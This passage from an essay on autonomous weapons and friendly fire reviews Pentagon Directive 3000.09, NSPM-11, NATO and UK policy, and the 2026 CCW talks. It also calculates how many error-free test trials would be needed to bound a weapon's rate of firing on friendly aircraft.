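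Older automated weapons mostly fit the second description. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that has protected warships since 1980, can search for, track and fire at incoming objects without an operator's input. Sari observes that militaries have used such systems mainly against missiles and aircraft, which are military by nature, and in places with few civilians. Using them this way makes it easier to comply with the law but doesn't protect friendly forces, because a friendly fighter jet is also military by nature.

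### The Pentagon's directive

American military rules draw less of a distinction between civilian and friendly victims. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The definition applies equally to a mistaken strike on a friendly tank or a bus full of civilians, and it includes civilian damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

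The definition is less clear when a person makes the mistake. The captain of the Gettysburg intended to destroy a radar contact that the crew thought was a cruise missile, but it was an American jet. This was an unintended engagement if the intended target was a cruise missile, but not if it was the contact itself.

The directive requires realistic testing of hardware and software to provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimize the chance and consequences of failures that could cause an unintended engagement. The weapon must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates.

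Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reported that commanders and operators must use these weapons with appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement.

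The directive exempts some weapons from the senior review but not from testing requirements. They include supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they don't select people as targets. The exemption is understandable, because armies have long experience with such weapons and crews may have only seconds to react. But a review focused on friendly fire would probably start with these weapons, because they do much the same job as Patriot in automatic mode, and Patriot's software contributed to the clearest cases of friendly fire by an automated weapon.

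The 2023 text may not remain in force for long. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required a review every year after that. No updated text appears to have been made public by early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon missed the deadline or updated the directive without releasing it. In October, *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported that Congress was considering at least some safeguards for autonomous systems.

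The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and rigorous testing, but it never mentions friendly fire. Its policy on reliability refers to protecting American troops from the danger that a company or an enemy might disable or alter a system the troops depend on. The appeals court judges expressed the same worry in the Anthropic case.

### Rules about performance, not rewards

None of these rules specifies how a developer should reward a learning system. The memorandum comes closest by requiring AI to be "steerable", meaning that its internal behavior can be shaped to pursue given objectives. A friendly-kill penalty is one way to do that, but a developer could also use a filter, better training examples or handwritten rules. The memorandum also defines reliability as performing as required without failure under given conditions, and robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances,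 including ones the system was not intended for.

NATO's rules also focus on processes and performance. Sari describes the alliance's targeting cycle, in which staff repeatedly narrow a pool of possible targets until commanders approve some of them for attack. Several people therefore have a chance to notice a friendly unit on the list, but not one that arrives in the target area after approval. Under NATO's 2021 principles for military AI, systems should be reliable, and users should be able to detect unintended consequences and switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. Since 2022, British policy has opposed weapons that select and attack targets without appropriate human involvement. Neither NATO's principles nor the British policy prescribes a method for training the systems.

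China has paid more attention to learning. Its 2018 paper for the UN talks listed five characteristics of the weapons it thought the talks should cover, including the ability to learn from the environment and expand their capabilities beyond human expectations. This criterion would exclude a weapon whose software stops learning before deployment, like the policies in the dogfight simulator, so it has little bearing on how developers set penalties.

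Leaving rewards out of the rules seems sensible. If a rule required a penalty for friendly kills, a developer could comply by subtracting a thousandth of a point, and even a large penalty does nothing if the software mistakes friends for enemies. But it would be useful for rules to require developers to tell testers how the software was scored in training and what the training games were like. Testers would then know to try an aircraft with four teammates if it had trained with only one, and to switch off some transponders if every teammate in training had a working one.

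### The UN talks

The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive injury or can't distinguish civilians from soldiers. On November 21, 2026, the treaty's review conference ended with an agreement to develop new rules within two years. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel were among the countries opposed. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding.

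*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critic's account, describes how the wording became weaker during the final night. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By about 2:00 on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected, and by 3:30 "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

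Løvold blames both Russia and the United States in the headline, but attributes the last objections to Russia. The United States had joined Russia in weakening earlier drafts. Because the conference works by consensus, either country can block a binding agreement later. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to seek them outside it. A diplomat who favored new laws told Reuters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

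Rules written to protect civilians could also protect soldiers. Limiting how long a weapon may search, or how far it may travel, would give it fewer chances to encounter a friendly vehicle. Requiring that a person be able to switch it off would help stop repeated friendly-fire attacks. However, a rule that allowed autonomous weapons to attack only military vehicles would protect civilians but not friendly tanks.

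### Why friendly fire is missing from the debate

Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, compared autonomous weapons with software that only advises people on targets in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (2025). They wrote that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can lead immediately to lethal action without human input, while one by advisory software causes harm only if a person acts on it. They also found that both share known reliability problems, and that people may rely too heavily on advisory software.

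That comparison applies equally to friendly fire, but SIPRI's report discusses unintended harm in terms of humanitarian concerns and international law. It adopts a definition of military targeting as the use of force against people or objects outside the warring parties' control. Read literally, that definition leaves out an army's own troops. The choice is reasonable for a report on diplomacy, but it means a reader could follow the policy debate closely and learn little about friendly fire.

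Diplomats probably concentrate on civilians for several reasons. Treaties mainly govern what states do to one another and to people who are not fighting. When an army kills its own soldiers, there is usually no foreign government to complain. Campaign groups also have good reason to focus on civilians, who never agreed to take part and have no say in which weapons an army buys. Many governments may assume that self-interest will keep an army from deploying weapons that endanger its own troops.

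Armies have practical reasons to study friendly fire. They need to explain the deaths to the victims' units and families, decide whether to discipline anyone, and keep pilots willing to fly near their own air defenses. They also have access to radar recordings and witnesses, which outsiders rarely get. Most of the evidence about Patriot and the Gettysburg came from military investigations or from researchers who worked for the armed forces.

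Coalitions are an exception, because friendly fire between allies, such as Kuwait's shooting down of three American fighters in March 2026, can become an international dispute. But allies usually have strong reasons to settle the matter privately, since they need to keep fighting together.

The separation has a drawback, because records of friendly-fire accidents are also evidence about the danger to civilians. The same wrong label can kill a civilian or a teammate. Armies may investigate friendly-fire accidents more thoroughly than civilian deaths, because they can interview the survivors and recover the wreckage. Negotiators could learn a lot from these investigations about how automated weapons fail.

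### Three million trials

The Department of Defense requires sufficient confidence in a weapon but doesn't set a maximum error rate. Showing that a weapon fires on fewer than one in a million of the friendly contacts it meets would take a very long test record, even if the weapon made no errors.

Let *p* be the chance that the weapon fires on a friendly contact, and suppose that it meets *n* of them in independent trials without firing on any. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5 percent:

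(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 100 clean trials, the precise bound is 2.95 percent and the shortcut gives 3 percent. If the true rate were above the bound, the chance of a clean record would be less than 5 percent.

For scale, the last column of the table applies each bound to the 41,000 coalition sorties of 2003, counting each sortie as one contact.

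| Clean trials | Upper bound on the rate | Friendly aircraft fired on in 41,000 flights at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 410 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 41 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.04 |

Patriot units shot down two aircraft in those 41,000 flights. To show that a new system was safer than that, testers would need about 61,500 trials without an error. Keeping friends to 1 percent of flagged contacts in that war would have required a rate of about 2.5 wrong flags per million, and showing that a system's rate was below that would take about 1.2 million error-free trials. If testing produced one friendly kill, the upper bound on the error rate would rise from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so ruling out a rate of one in a million would take 4.7 million trials.

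An army that flew 100 real aircraft past a weapon every day would need 82 years to complete three million trials. Playing 10,000 recorded flights a day to the software would cut that to 300 days, but recordings can't show how an enemy would jam the radar or how a crew would react to what it saw. A simulator can run millions of trials overnight, but it can include only the failures its programmers thought of.

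The trials also have to be independent. A thousand radar sweeps of one aircraft count as little more than one trial, and testing many copies of a weapon on the same day may provide little more evidence than testing one.

Testers can run far fewer trials if they know which friendly aircraft are at risk. Suppose 1 friendly aircraft in 20 has a faulty transponder, and the weapon never fires on the other 19. To keep the overall rate of firing on friendly aircraft below one in a million, the rate for those with faulty transponders has to be below 20 in a million. Showing this takes about 150,000 trials without a mistaken shot if testers use only aircraft with faulty transponders, instead of three million with ordinary traffic. This saving depends on aircraft with working transponders being safe, but the Gettysburg's IFF system sometimes failed to match genuine replies to the right radar tracks.

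Software updates make the task harder. If a developer changes the software every three months, testers would need about 33,000 clean trials a day to reach three million before the next version. If an update changed only the maps, for example, they could reuse earlier results after showing that it didn't affect identification or firing decisions. They couldn't assume earlier results still hold for a model retrained on new images, because retraining can also change its answers on old ones.
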